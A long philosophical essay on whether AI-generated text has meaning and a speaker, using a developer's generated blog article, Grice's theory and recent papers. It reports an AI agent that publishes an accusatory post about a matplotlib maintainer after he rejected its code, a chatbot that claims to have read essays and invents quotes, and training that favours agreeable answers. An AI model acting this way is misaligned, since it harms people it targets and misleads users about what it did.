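*Assertion* is putting a claim forward as true and becoming answerable for it. Pauline has asserted that Joe forgot his wallet. If Joe had his wallet but didn't bother to buy beer, her assertion is false, although she rightly implied that he bought none. If he forgot it but a friend lent him the money, her assertion is true, but Adrien wrongly believes that Joe bought no beer. She could have prevented that by adding "but Sam paid", without retracting her assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes speakers cancelling an implication in this way.

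If Pauline recites the same four words in a pronunciation class, they keep their sentence meaning, but she means nothing about Joe and asserts nothing. Critics suspect that a generated article is roughly like this, with meaningful sentences that nobody is using to tell the reader anything.

### The poem on the beach, and three other hard cases

In their 1982 essay *Against Theory*, the literary scholars Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone walking on a beach who finds squiggles in the sand that spell out a stanza by Wordsworth. A wave washes up and, as it recedes, leaves the next stanza below the first. The walker may decide that somebody is writing by some hidden means, or that the sea made the marks by accident. Knapp and Michaels argue that anyone who takes the marks as meaningful is already assuming an author, and that without one the marks only look like words.

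The marks may still have meaning even though, as Knapp and Michaels rightly say, nobody means anything by them. *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory*, an essay largely sympathetic to the pair, points out that the walker can still read the marks after deciding that the tide made them. If a French friend asks what they mean, the walker can translate them, at most beginning with "It would mean". The philosopher Richard Rorty went further in a reply quoted in *Was This Trip Really Necessary?*, arguing that a reader can treat even the spots on a rock as any English sentence, given some way to map the spots onto English.

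Rorty's reply implies that text needs very little to be legible. If the waves had spelled "quicksand ahead", a walker who knew how the words got there could read the warning but would have no reason to turn back. The sea's poem has sentence meaning, or something very close to it, but there is no speaker who means or asserts anything by it.

Diaries are a difficulty for Grice's account because the writer may intend no audience. A woman writes "I no longer love him" and burns the notebook the same night. She intends nobody to read the sentence, so it fails Grice's conditions, yet it could hardly express her thought more plainly. Someone who keeps her diaries could count as her own audience, because in ten years she will trust the entry as something she wrote to record what she felt, but this doesn't work for the burnt notebook. The better conclusion is that Grice describes telling, and that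 people can put a thought into words without telling anyone. If the first woman's brother reads the page before it burns, he finds out what she thinks without her having told him. So writing that communicates nothing to anyone could still satisfy a reader who wants to see how somebody thinks, as long as a person did the thinking and the words record it.

A person can mean something by words that somebody else composed, as when a neighbour sends a widow a printed sympathy card. The card company's employee wrote "Thinking of you at this difficult time" with no particular death in mind, and so told the widow nothing. The neighbour who signs and posts the card intends her to believe that the neighbour is thinking of her, and to believe it because she recognises that intention. This meets all of Grice's conditions. If the shop had posted an identical card by mistake, nobody would have offered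 her condolences. It is a further question whether a sender can also mean something by 900 words they have only skimmed, rather than one familiar sentence.

At a railway station, a computer joins recorded fragments into "The train now arriving at platform 2 is the 10.14 to Leeds." The actor who recorded "Leeds" years ago meant nothing about this train, and perhaps no employee knows that the announcement is playing. Yet the announcement can be false, unlike a natural sign such as the measles spots. If a sensor fails and the train is going to York, the announcement still means that it is going to Leeds. Grice noticed a similar puzzle about traffic lights. He was inclined to agree that the change to red meant that traffic was to stop, but he found it very unnatural to add that the city corporation meant this. He settled for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions".

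For the announcement, that somebody is the railway company, which decided in advance what each combination of fragments would tell passengers and when it would play. Passengers blame the company when the announcement is wrong. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, whose subtitle mentions "design intention", argues that a language model's output can have meaning and be true or false even though no chain of human communication connects the model's use of a name to the thing named. The parallel with the railway is limited, because the railway's engineers settled every possible message beforehand, whereas nobody at OpenAI decided what ChatGPT would tell readers about databases.

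### Does a text need its author?

Many literary critics would reject the whole approach, since they hold that readers can interpret a text without asking what its author had in mind. Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, argued that the poet's intention is no standard for judging a poem. If the poet carried the intention out, the poem shows it, and if not, the critic has to search letters and reported conversations for something that isn't in the poem. Wimsatt later explained that they had meant the argument to cover interpretation too.

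Wimsatt and Beardsley tested the idea on a stanza by John Donne that includes the line "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares". A critic had taken the line to be about the new astronomy, in which the earth moves round the sun, because Donne certainly followed the subject. Wimsatt and Beardsley preferred to read it as describing an earthquake, on the evidence of the words alone. They argued that harm and fear suit an earthquake better than the earth's smooth, regular orbit. Donne also writes that men reckon what the movement "did and meant", and the past tense fits a tremor that has ended better than an orbit that never stops.

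Barthes (1967) went further in *The Death of the Author*, arguing that writing destroys every voice, so nobody will ever know who is speaking. His example is a sentence about womanhood from a story by Balzac. The speaker might be the story's hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the author airing literary ideas about women, or universal wisdom. In Barthes's view, a text is a "tissue of quotations" from the surrounding culture, its writer can only mix what others have already written, and it becomes a whole only in the reader.

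Intentionalists, who hold that a text means what its author meant by it, can accept the earthquake reading. They say Donne meant an earthquake, and that the wording is the best evidence for it. Knapp and Michaels think there is no choice to make between text and intention, because "the meaning of a text is simply identical to the author's intended meaning". Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, applies this axiom to student essays and to chatbots. A later essay in the debate, *Reply to Suther and Bewes*, shows why the rules of a language may not be enough to settle what a remark means. A girl who is being mean and a boy who is trying to be kind might both tell a friend, "You're looking better." The grammar and vocabulary are the same both times, so the friend can't tell from them which remark was an insult.

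If meaning is whatever the author intends, however, people could privately make their words mean anything. *Interchange I* gives the example of a stranded driver who concentrates on the thought that the car emerged from a cloud of argon while telling a passing motorist that it ran out of gas. The motorist offers a lift to the next service station and is only puzzled when the driver explains the intended meaning. This is a real difficulty, but Grice can deal with it because he requires a speaker to think there is some chance that the audience will recognise the intention. A driver who gives no hint of argon can't seriously think the motorist might recognise it.

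For an article about someone's trade, the dispute matters less than its slogans suggest. Wimsatt and Beardsley contrast poems with practical messages, which are "successful if and only if we correctly infer the intention". Barthes describes what happens once people narrate facts "no longer with a view to acting directly on reality". The developer's advice about databases is much closer to a practical message than to a poem, so neither essay does much to defend it. The essays would better support a generated sonnet, though Wimsatt and Beardsley assumed that even a poem's words come "out of a head, not out of a hat".

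### The dispute after ChatGPT

In 1982 the beach was only a thought experiment, but by 2023 millions of people were reading fluent text that no person had worded. *Again Theory* (2023), a forum on the blog of *Critical Inquiry*, the journal that had published Knapp and Michaels's essay, returned to the essay for that reason. The forum included Hannes Bajohr's "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach".

*The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (Underwood, 2023), from the same forum, argues that language models vindicate Barthes and his contemporary Michel Foucault, who had treated language as a shared system that shapes what anyone can think. The models imitate a large body of writing instead of an individual mind, and they turned out to work. Underwood enjoys the irony that humanists trained on Foucault now side with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by computer scientists and linguists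 arguing that people use language to convey communicative intentions. But he also notes that to turn its earlier model GPT-3 into ChatGPT, OpenAI had to train it to tell its own words from the user's, which brought back a rough equivalent of speakers and their intentions.

The models' success is good evidence that much of what makes prose fluent is shared among writers, but it does little to show that readers can do without an author when they want to know what happened to somebody's database. Underwood doesn't claim that they can, and he says that nothing in his essay proves humanists should welcome the models.

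Katz was less happy with the choice of text. He writes that Knapp and Michaels's view allows one to say only that ChatGPT's output isn't really text and that people who find meaning in it are deluded. He also doubts that human writing passes the test as easily as they suppose. A student's first intention is to complete the assignment and get a satisfactory grade, and the argument may be the student's guess at what this teacher will consider strong. Grice can set the grade aside as a further aim, but the guesswork is harder to dismiss. Even without a machine, a student who strings together academic-sounding phrases without holding any view is not telling the teacher what they think.

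The delusion charge is also hard to reconcile with how people complain about chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to have read every word, then quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that anyone who accuses a chatbot of making things up already takes its sentences to have their ordinary meaning. If ChatGPT's output were only marks that look like words, it could not have misquoted Guinzburg.

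Stone and Stojnić argue that the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" keeps its ordinary meaning when Anthropic's chatbot Claude outputs it, because the social conventions and mechanical processes behind human language give sentences their meaning without requiring a chatbot to have intentions. They leave aside the harder question of whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital. Their position seems the most sensible one available, and it gives very little support to defenders of generated articles, since they call meaning "a low bar" and deny that clearing it is any endorsement. By contrast, Bunz argues in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* (*Critical Inquiry*, 2026) that a model's calculation of meaning has a fundamentally different place in the world from ours, even if the two look alike on the surface.

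Suppose the developer's article contains the sentence "I learned to test my backups the hard way." Anyone who reads English knows what it means. But it tells readers something in Grice's sense only if somebody intends them to believe it, partly because they recognise that intention. The candidates are the model, which chose the words but never had the experience they describe, and the developer, who put their name to the sentence but may not have noticed it. Does either of them mean it?

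## Whether the language model means anything by its words

If the model means what it outputs, the speaker in the developer's article is the model, not the person named as the author. Some philosophers doubt that a model can mean anything. Two of them go further and deny that its sentences have any meaning, in which case the article would have no more meaning than the marks that the waves left on the beach.

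### An argument that the output is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.

It follows that the output of ChatGPT or Gemini has no literal meaning, so it lacks sentence meaning as well as speaker meaning. "Restore a backup to a spare machine every month" would be a string of characters that only looks like advice.

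The case for the premise about meaning starts with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a bat used in sports. Everyone else can see this, so they naturally suppose that she means the sports bat and is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false, because she was talking about an animal. If so, her intention determines what her sentence means even when every listener has good reason to interpret it differently.

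Other words, such as "tall", have a single meaning but need something filled in. Sita babysits Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, and says, "Malik is quite tall." The average boy of his age is between 102 and 109 centimetres, so she is right if she is comparing him with five-year-olds and wrong if she is comparing him with people in general. Her intention determines which comparison applies. The developer's article might contain the sentence "Our database was quite small", which is true compared with a bank's database and false compared with a hobbyist's. A person who wrote it would have had some comparison in mind. If a model has none, the reader has no intended comparison to identify.

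Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the problem affects all sentences, including those without words like these. Marks on a page have no meaning by themselves, and endlessly many possible languages could assign them different meanings. "There is something in the boot" concerns footwear in Canada and may concern the back of a car in Britain. Something about the speaker has to tie the words to one set of conventions, though it need not be a conscious decision. Sita has a concept of the animal, that concept forms part of her belief about the window, and the belief leads her to say "bat", which is enough for what they call an implicit intention.

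They deny that models have even this much. A model works on numbers that stand for tokens, and tokens are often fragments of text that a program selected because they are common, whether or not they mean anything. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare how Sita and a model would answer someone who asks the way from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, then picks one of several ways of saying so, all of which express the same belief. A model picks among tokens that do not all express one belief. Because it picks partly at random, it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

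If all this is right, we need to explain why people find the output so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers supply the meaning themselves. Someone who comes across an ant's trail that spells out Sita's sentence will read it automatically, in effect pretending that a competent English speaker produced it. They call the result ersatz meaning. The same pretence often helps people learn from chatbots. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. In their view, there is no fact about which kind of bat the sentence concerns. But the sentence is true and relevant if "bat" means the animal, and obviously false if it means sports equipment, so readers choose the animal and learn something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also read ChatGPT's output this way when they credit it with the average height in the Malik example.

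Knowledge gained in this way doesn't come from testimony, in which someone asserts something so that others can rely on the speaker's knowledge or experience. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open what justifies relying on a chatbot if nobody vouches for its sentences. Even people who reject their main conclusion face that question.

### Words that keep their meaning without an intention

Stone and Stojnić argue that a word can have its ordinary meaning even when the speaker never intended to use it. In one of their examples, a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" and loses the point. In another, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm," which was meant for the doctor's child. A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

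They explain such slips with a standard psychological model of speech. A concept activates the matching entry in the speaker's mental dictionary, along with related entries, and sometimes the wrong one is selected. On their view, the selected entry determines which word the speaker has produced. This also explains Sita's case: when she said "bat", the entry for the animal was selected, so her sentence was about an animal and was false. The bat example therefore can't show that intentions fix meaning, because both theories imply the same result. In the quiz, where the intention and the selected word differ, the word determines the meaning.

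Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the contestant, despite the slip, at least intends to speak English and to say something, whereas a model intends nothing. To rebut this, their critics need to explain how words could keep their meaning when a system with no intentions produces them. Most appeal to where the words came from.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes a logic student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is one false sentence crediting him with a proof that was really Gödel's. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his single belief fits only Gödel. Similarly, most people who say "elm" and "beech" don't know how to tell the trees apart, but their words still pick out the right ones. Luke's word is connected to Peano because he got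 it from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. Ants that trace the same sentence in the sand have no such connection. A model trained on human writing has also taken its words from that community, so its lack of experience is no special obstacle to their referring. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, and they don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

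Hattiangadi and Schoubye question whether language models can borrow the reference of names from human speakers. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor, so whoever borrows a name must intend to keep its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention must amount to little more than going along with the community, and that nobody has shown that models lack it. Their reply may work for "Peano", which has one famous bearer, but it is weaker for "Muhammad", which has millions, because a general intention to speak as others do can't single out the man whose credit score a chatbot is reporting.

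In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) offers two ways a model's words could have meaning without an intention behind them. One adapts Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal directly with the thing named and can add to what the community knows about it. Consumers rely on the information producers have gathered, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod counts models as consumers of every name they use. The other way comes from Ruth Millikan, who holds that a word means what it does because speakers and hearers keep reproducing it for some purpose it serves. An ant's trail reproduces nothing, but a model outputs a word because of patterns in how people have used it, and people used it that way because of what it does for them.

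The idea of a consumer fits the developer's article well. A model can pass on what thousands of engineers have written about failed backups, in words that mean what the engineers' words meant, but it cannot add any experience of an outage. The developer could be a producer if they have ever lost a database, but the reader learns nothing from that experience unless the developer includes it in the prompt or the draft.

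As Stone and Stojnić explain, a modern language model adjusts the vector, or list of numbers, for each word according to the words around it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are therefore also mistaken when they write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever thing it refers to, which is true only of older systems and the first step in newer ones. During training, the vectors for "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" move away from those for "racket" near "din" and "banging", and there is good evidence that trained models separate word senses in this way. The model's internal state for "bat" in the answer about flying mammals would then differ from its state in a cricket report. Neither those numbers nor the firing of a nerve cell is intrinsically about animals, so in both cases the link to animals has to come from somewhere else.

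Sentences like the one about Malik are harder. Grindrod concedes that words such as "that" remain a problem, because the usual substitutes for a speaker's intention include pointing and tone of voice, which a text model doesn't have. Stone and Stojnić think rules of language determine what such words refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the sentence describes Liz's response to the tickling, and Stanley if it describes two parallel attacks. The connection between the clauses therefore settles who "him" is. But something still has to determine that connection, and when the speaker is a person, it is tempting to say that the speaker's intention does.

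The rest of an article usually makes clear what a sentence like "Our database was quite small" means. If the paragraph before it describes the systems that banks run, readers know the database was small compared with those. If nothing in the article supplies a comparison, the sentence is unclear, as it would be in a careless human article. Readers could write to a human author and ask what was meant, but there may be no answer if a language model wrote the sentence. Still, one unclear sentence is no reason to call the other 890 words meaningless.

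Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a comparison between models and photocopiers, which they credit to Lederman and Mahowald. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, though the copier intends nothing. They reply in part that a model is insensitive to meaning. If a community wrote exactly the same sentences as English speakers but meant different things by them, a model trained on that writing would end up with the same parameters and output. But a photocopier is just as insensitive to meaning, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. Their stronger argument is that a copier preserves a text somebody wrote. Nobody wrote the developer's article before the model produced it. The article's words can inherit their meanings from the people who used them before, but the article has no earlier author whose message it could carry.

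### Could the model be the speaker?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the most generous view of models, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. As Stone and Stojnić report it, ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", which asserts things, asks questions, and has beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever start from the fact that people make sense of chatbots by crediting them with such states. They consider these judgements so reliable that philosophers should be slow to overrule them, even if keeping them means rebuilding theories of mind designed for humans.

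People have wrongly credited machines with understanding before. Bonard retells the history of ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It searched for words like "mother" and returned a stock reply, or turned the user's own sentence into a question. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Her impression that ELIZA understood her was not evidence that it did. Bonard adds that nobody can read a modern model's code to show that it lacks understanding, as they could with ELIZA, and warns that it would be prejudice to deny that a machine understands no matter what it does.

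The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known sceptical argument in 2020, before ChatGPT. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't work out a useful reply because it knows nothing of bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, discusses the octopus alongside John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980,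 in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling symbols but understands none of it.

The octopus thought experiment has turned out to be a poor guide to what machines would fail to do. Chatbots answer questions about bears and sticks well, because people have written so much about both. Its premise that the machine learns from text alone is also dated, since many current models train on photographs as well as text, and agents built on them run programs and read the results. When an agent tries to restore a backup, receives an error and reports that the restore failed, its report is based partly on the event itself, and not only on what other people have written about similar events.

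The demand for an intention remains. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say their point differs from Bender and Koller's, because having encountered both kinds of bat doesn't settle which one a speaker is talking about. Even so, a model that can process images seems closer to meeting their standard, which requires an internal state that corresponds to the animal and leads to the word. If a model contained a state that responded to photographs of the animal but not of the sports equipment, and that state caused it to output "bat", it would have something close to what they describe in Sita, though this would not show that the model was telling anyone anything.

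Stone and Stojnić doubt that a language model means anything by its words. Training favours replies that score well, and a reply's score need not depend on any message. They imagine a scoring system that favours agreeable wording, so that a user who asks whether P or Q is right, and leans towards P, gets "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is. The reply includes "yes" because the word pleases users, not to convey agreement. They also follow philosophers who treat an intention as a commitment. On this view, someone who intends to explain a fault stops considering replies that would leave it unexplained. It isn't clear that a system choosing the highest-scoring text commits itself to anything. They think web search, written reasoning and tools change little, because the preferences learned in training still guide the choice of words.

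Being trained only to complete text doesn't show that a model lacks intentions. Bonard points out that such a system might develop intermediate goals because they help it complete text, including the goal of working out what a writer is trying to communicate. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people form intentions unrelated to that, such as explaining a fault in a database. Neither selection nor training determines everything that goes on inside what it produces, so the only way to find out whether a model has intentions is to examine its internal workings.

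Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied whether language models register what a user intends by a message. Someone who shares a finished project, for example, may want recognition for the achievement but get a critique of the code. Kwon used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a model's internal numbers. In all six models tested, from four families, the probes could distinguish users who wanted recognition from users who wanted an evaluation, but three of the models failed to act on the difference by default. This is evidence that models represent other people's communicative intentions, which is half of what a Gricean conversation needs, but not that they have such intentions of their own.

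Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes the clearest experiment on whether a model represents words before it outputs them. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, they found internal activity that represented the word "rabbit", which then ended the line. When they suppressed that activity, the model ended the line with "habit". When they replaced it with activity representing "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". Although the model outputs one token at a time, it can settle on a word well in advance and choose the earlier words to fit.

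A poet who picks "rabbit" as a rhyme has planned a word but has not yet decided to tell anyone anything. On Grice's account, a speaker who means something intends another person to believe it, partly by recognising that intention. Better evidence that a model does this would be an internal state that represented what the reader should come to believe and controlled the output across many different wordings. Changing that state should change the message, not just the vocabulary. If the reader's reply then showed a misunderstanding, the model should try another way to produce the same belief. Bonard proposes testing for such abilities through behaviour, by adapting experiments psychologists already use on people, which would avoid having to decode the network.

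Gvoždiak objects that Gricean theories rest on assumptions about humans that suit predictive systems poorly, and prefers theories that describe communication in terms of probabilities. That may be good advice for someone studying how chatbots handle conversation. But readers who complain that nobody is behind an article have an ordinary human expectation, which Grice describes well, and their complaint is reasonable if models are the wrong sort of thing to meet it.

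### An article that nobody requested

In February 2026, an AI agent gave philosophers a case that is harder to dismiss than a chatbot's reply. An account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, saw that the change came from an AI agent and closed the request. According to Willison, the account then told him, "Judge the code, not the coder," and linked to a blog post it had written about him.

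The post was about 1,100 words long and accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the opening, which complains that he closed the request "Not because it was wrong. Not because it broke anything" but because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome.

It matters whether a person was behind the article, and the evidence is incomplete. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 straight hours, and that the article appeared eight hours into that period. This suggests that software was running the account, but a person could have stepped in for ten minutes. 404 Media is more cautious. It calls the account an "alleged AI agent" and notes that humans had been posing as agents on Moltbook,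 a social network for AI agents.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator's statement appears in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a partial copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post. In it, the operator describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to "blog frequently" about its work. When the agent mentioned other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up, but has a strong motive to avoid blame. If the denial is true, nobody asked for this particular post, although the operator had asked for blog posts in general.

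The article plainly has sentence meaning. It made claims about why Shambaugh had closed the request, and he could dispute them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that readers gave it an ersatz meaning and that this was enough to harm him. That position is consistent, but it would imply that an ersatz accusation has the same effects as a real one and differs only in having no accuser.

This output also comes closer to speaker meaning than most. The post identified its target, responded to something he had just done, and reached him through a comment addressed to him. Its purpose was open, unlike that of the handkerchief planted near a murder. The post's first sentence, about having a request to matplotlib closed, described something that had happened to the account at most a few hours earlier. No such event lies behind the sentence "I learned to test my backups the hard way" in the developer's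 article.

The same behaviour could also be imitation. Programmers have written many indignant posts about maintainers who rejected their work, and a model with a rejection in front of it and standing instructions to blog could produce another by following the pattern. The account's later output doesn't suggest a steady speaker with a view of events. In one comment, it reported that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but it gave its own name as the operator's. The operator also says they switched between models from several companies, so there may not have been a single model that could mean what the account wrote. The published record isn't enough to decide between the explanations, but the complete logs might show whether anything in the system represented what Shambaugh was supposed to believe.

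Assertion would require more than an intention, because someone who asserts a claim becomes answerable for it. The news site Ars Technica later covered the affair in an article with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site admitted this and its reporter apologised, and readers knew whom to trust less next time. Willison notes that the agent's account also posted an apology. But Shambaugh observes that anyone can edit such an agent or copy it endlessly, and that nobody could trace this one to a person. An apology puts very little at stake when the account's owner can delete it and restart under another name. Whether the operator should answer for the post instead depends on how responsible people are for text they publish but didn't write.

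### What readers can take from the sentences

There is a strong case that the language model's sentences have meaning. The case that the model itself means nothing by them is weaker, but present evidence still favors it. If the sentences have meaning but the model means nothing by them, this matters to readers of the developer's article much more for some sentences than for others.

The advice "Restore a backup to a spare machine to find out whether it works" loses little if nobody means it. Readers can understand it, judge whether it makes sense, and try it on their own machines. They may also have found that chatbots are usually right about this sort of thing. Either way, they don't need anyone to vouch for it. Train passengers can likewise rely on a recorded announcement of their destination, even though the actor who recorded "Leeds" doesn't know where the train is going.

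Readers can't check the sentence "I learned to test my backups the hard way", and they would gain nothing from trying it out. Its value depends on someone having lost data and now warning others. A model can produce a true-sounding sentence about a lost database whether or not any database was lost, so such a sentence is no substitute for a warning from experience.

If Cappelen and Dever were right, the article would have a speaker, but readers would be no better off. The model would be asserting, under someone else's name, that it had learned the hard way to test its backups, which is false because it never had any.

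The complaint that nobody is behind a generated article is therefore wrong if it means that the words are gibberish, and it is a poor reason to reject instructions that readers can test. It is a serious objection to an article that offers somebody's experience or judgement, because the model can't supply either. If anyone is telling readers about those backups, it must be the developer, who typed 40 words and skimmed the rest.

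## Whether the person who publishes generated text is speaking through it

Audiences take a president to mean a speech even when someone else wrote it. Andy Budd, who used to run the design company Clearleft, thinks the same should hold for articles written with AI. In *If you can’t be bothered to write it* (2026), he recalls hearing Ben Rhodes describe writing speeches for Barack Obama. Obama supplied the argument, the structure, the tone and some of the lines, Rhodes turned these into a draft, and Obama reworked it until it sounded like him. Budd uses ChatGPT in a similar way. He dictates a long stream of thoughts, gets back a rough draft, and then edits it by hand or asks for changes, sometimes a few dozen times. An article that might once have taken days now takes a few hours.

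Budd also thinks that refusing such articles is unfair. Executives have communications staff, and Budd, who has mild dyslexia, once had colleagues who checked and restructured drafts, but people who work alone have nobody to ask. Readers who accept the executive's article and refuse theirs favour those who can afford help. People with speech impairments have even more at stake. *I, Robot?* (2025), a study of AI in the communication devices some of them use, cites earlier research in which users worried that others would think them lazy or inauthentic for relying on generated replies. Yet someone who picks a suggested sentence because it is what they want to tell a listener meets Grice's conditions, just as the neighbour who posts a printed sympathy card does.

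### What makes the speech the president's

Budd's comparison works because Obama supplied the argument, revised the draft's wording, presumably believed the result, and answered for it afterwards. This is a clear case of endorsement, which means taking words one did not write and adopting them as one's own assertion. But a speaker can skip some of these steps and still be speaking, because the steps serve different purposes.

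Suppose a president sees a speech for the first time on the teleprompter and reads out a promise to veto a bill. The president has made that promise without supplying the argument or revising the draft, and voters can rightly complain if the president then signs the bill. If the president never intended to veto it, the promise was a lie, but the president still made it. Supplying the argument and revising the draft matter because they let a historian learn from a speech how the president thought.

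Someone who publishes a text without noticing one of its claims isn't asserting that claim, because nobody can intend readers to believe a sentence without knowing it is there. The publisher can still be responsible for the claim. A tenant who signs a lease without reading the clause that imposes a cleaning fee may owe the fee, even though the tenant never told the landlord anything about cleaning. Similarly, whoever ran the crabby-rathbun account could owe Scott Shambaugh an apology for its post without having accused him of anything.

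The comparison with Rhodes has two weaknesses. People know that presidents have speechwriters, but readers of a personal blog expect its owner to have done the thinking. The blogger Aytas writes, "When someone publishes something under their name, I assume they thought about it." A speechwriter can also ask whether a story about the president's grandmother is true, and could lose the job for inventing one.

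### The developer's article, claim by claim

Suppose the developer's 40-word prompt was: "Write a 900-word blog post for my portfolio about why small companies should test their backups. Say that a backup nobody has restored can't be trusted, recommend a monthly restore, and make it sound personal. I'm applying for infrastructure jobs."

The developer means the claims in the prompt. The developer believed that nobody should trust an untested backup, wanted readers to believe it too, and had a model write the sentences, much as Obama had Rhodes write his speeches.

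Other claims were new to the developer, who read them and agreed, as with the sympathy card. For example, the article might advise restoring to a spare machine, so that a failed test can't damage the live database. The developer hadn't thought to mention this but knows why it is right and is happy to have said it.

It works less well when the developer has no independent reason to agree with the text. If the article says that most failed restores come from missing configuration files, a developer who has never looked into it may find the claim plausible and leave it in. They now believe the claim and want readers to believe it, so they mean it. But a reader who accepts it because a working developer made it is trusting the model, and has no way of knowing that.

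The developer skimmed past other sentences, such as "I learned to test my backups the hard way." They had asked for a personal tone, and the model invented an experience. Since the developer never noticed the sentence, they didn't mean it, so it isn't quite a lie even if they never lost any data, though it is still their fault. If an interviewer asks what happened, they will have to make up a story or admit that nothing did. If they had noticed the sentence and kept it because it sounded good, it would be a lie.

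The engineer who gave a model six pages of notes, by contrast, supplied most of the article's claims, checked the rest against the records, and could answer questions about any of them. The article is the engineer's by the same standard that makes the speech Obama's.

### "Just give me the prompt"

Readers who suspect that a person contributed only two of a text's forty claims often ask for just those two. Hidde, in *The human input is more interesting*, quotes the computer scientist Clayton Ramsey, who would rather read the prompt because the output "has less substance". *just posting some prompts* quotes two more people who want to see prompts. Jacob Falkovich says that models write well enough for someone who tells them exactly what to say, but that anyone who can do that should tell readers the same thing. Byrne Hobart wants the prompt so that ChatGPT can write a version suited to Hobart's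 interests.

Information theory supports them in the simplest case, where the person's thoughts affect the article only through the prompt. Let *T* be the person's thoughts, *P* the prompt and *A* the article, and let *I*(*X*; *Y*) measure how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Then *I*(*T*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *P*) by the data processing inequality, so the article can't reveal more about what the person thinks than the prompt does. The rest of the article's content comes from the model, and readers can consult a model themselves.

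The inequality stops applying once the person does anything to shape the text after sending the prompt. Choosing the best of eight drafts can add up to three bits of information, as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. A few dozen rounds of correction, like Budd's, can add far more.

Real prompts differ in how much thought they contain. *just posting some prompts* covers eleven research reports that its author produced with Claude. In one prompt, the author asks for a comparison of criminal law in eleven countries and lists the topics to include. The prompt contains no claim about criminal law, so it shows only what the author was curious about. In another, the author proposes that debates about advanced AI conceal a conflict between "successionists", who think conscious AI systems should receive nearly all the world's resources, and people who put humans first. The author then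 divides successionism into hard and soft versions. A reader could get the author's idea from that prompt in a minute.

The author could recover the original prompts for only five of the eleven reports. For the other six, the post gives the specification that Claude wrote from the prompt, so even in this post readers are often reading the model's wording. An automated check on LessWrong, a forum for essays about reasoning and AI, rejected the post as AI-assisted work.

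Asking for the prompt makes less sense when the person supplied a lot of material. The engineer's six pages would be full of server names and times, and few readers would finish them. Commenters on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a LessWrong essay that also makes this demand, add that useful text often comes from a long conversation with many corrections. A reader also can't reliably recreate an article from its prompt, because the same prompt gives different results each time and companies keep changing their models.

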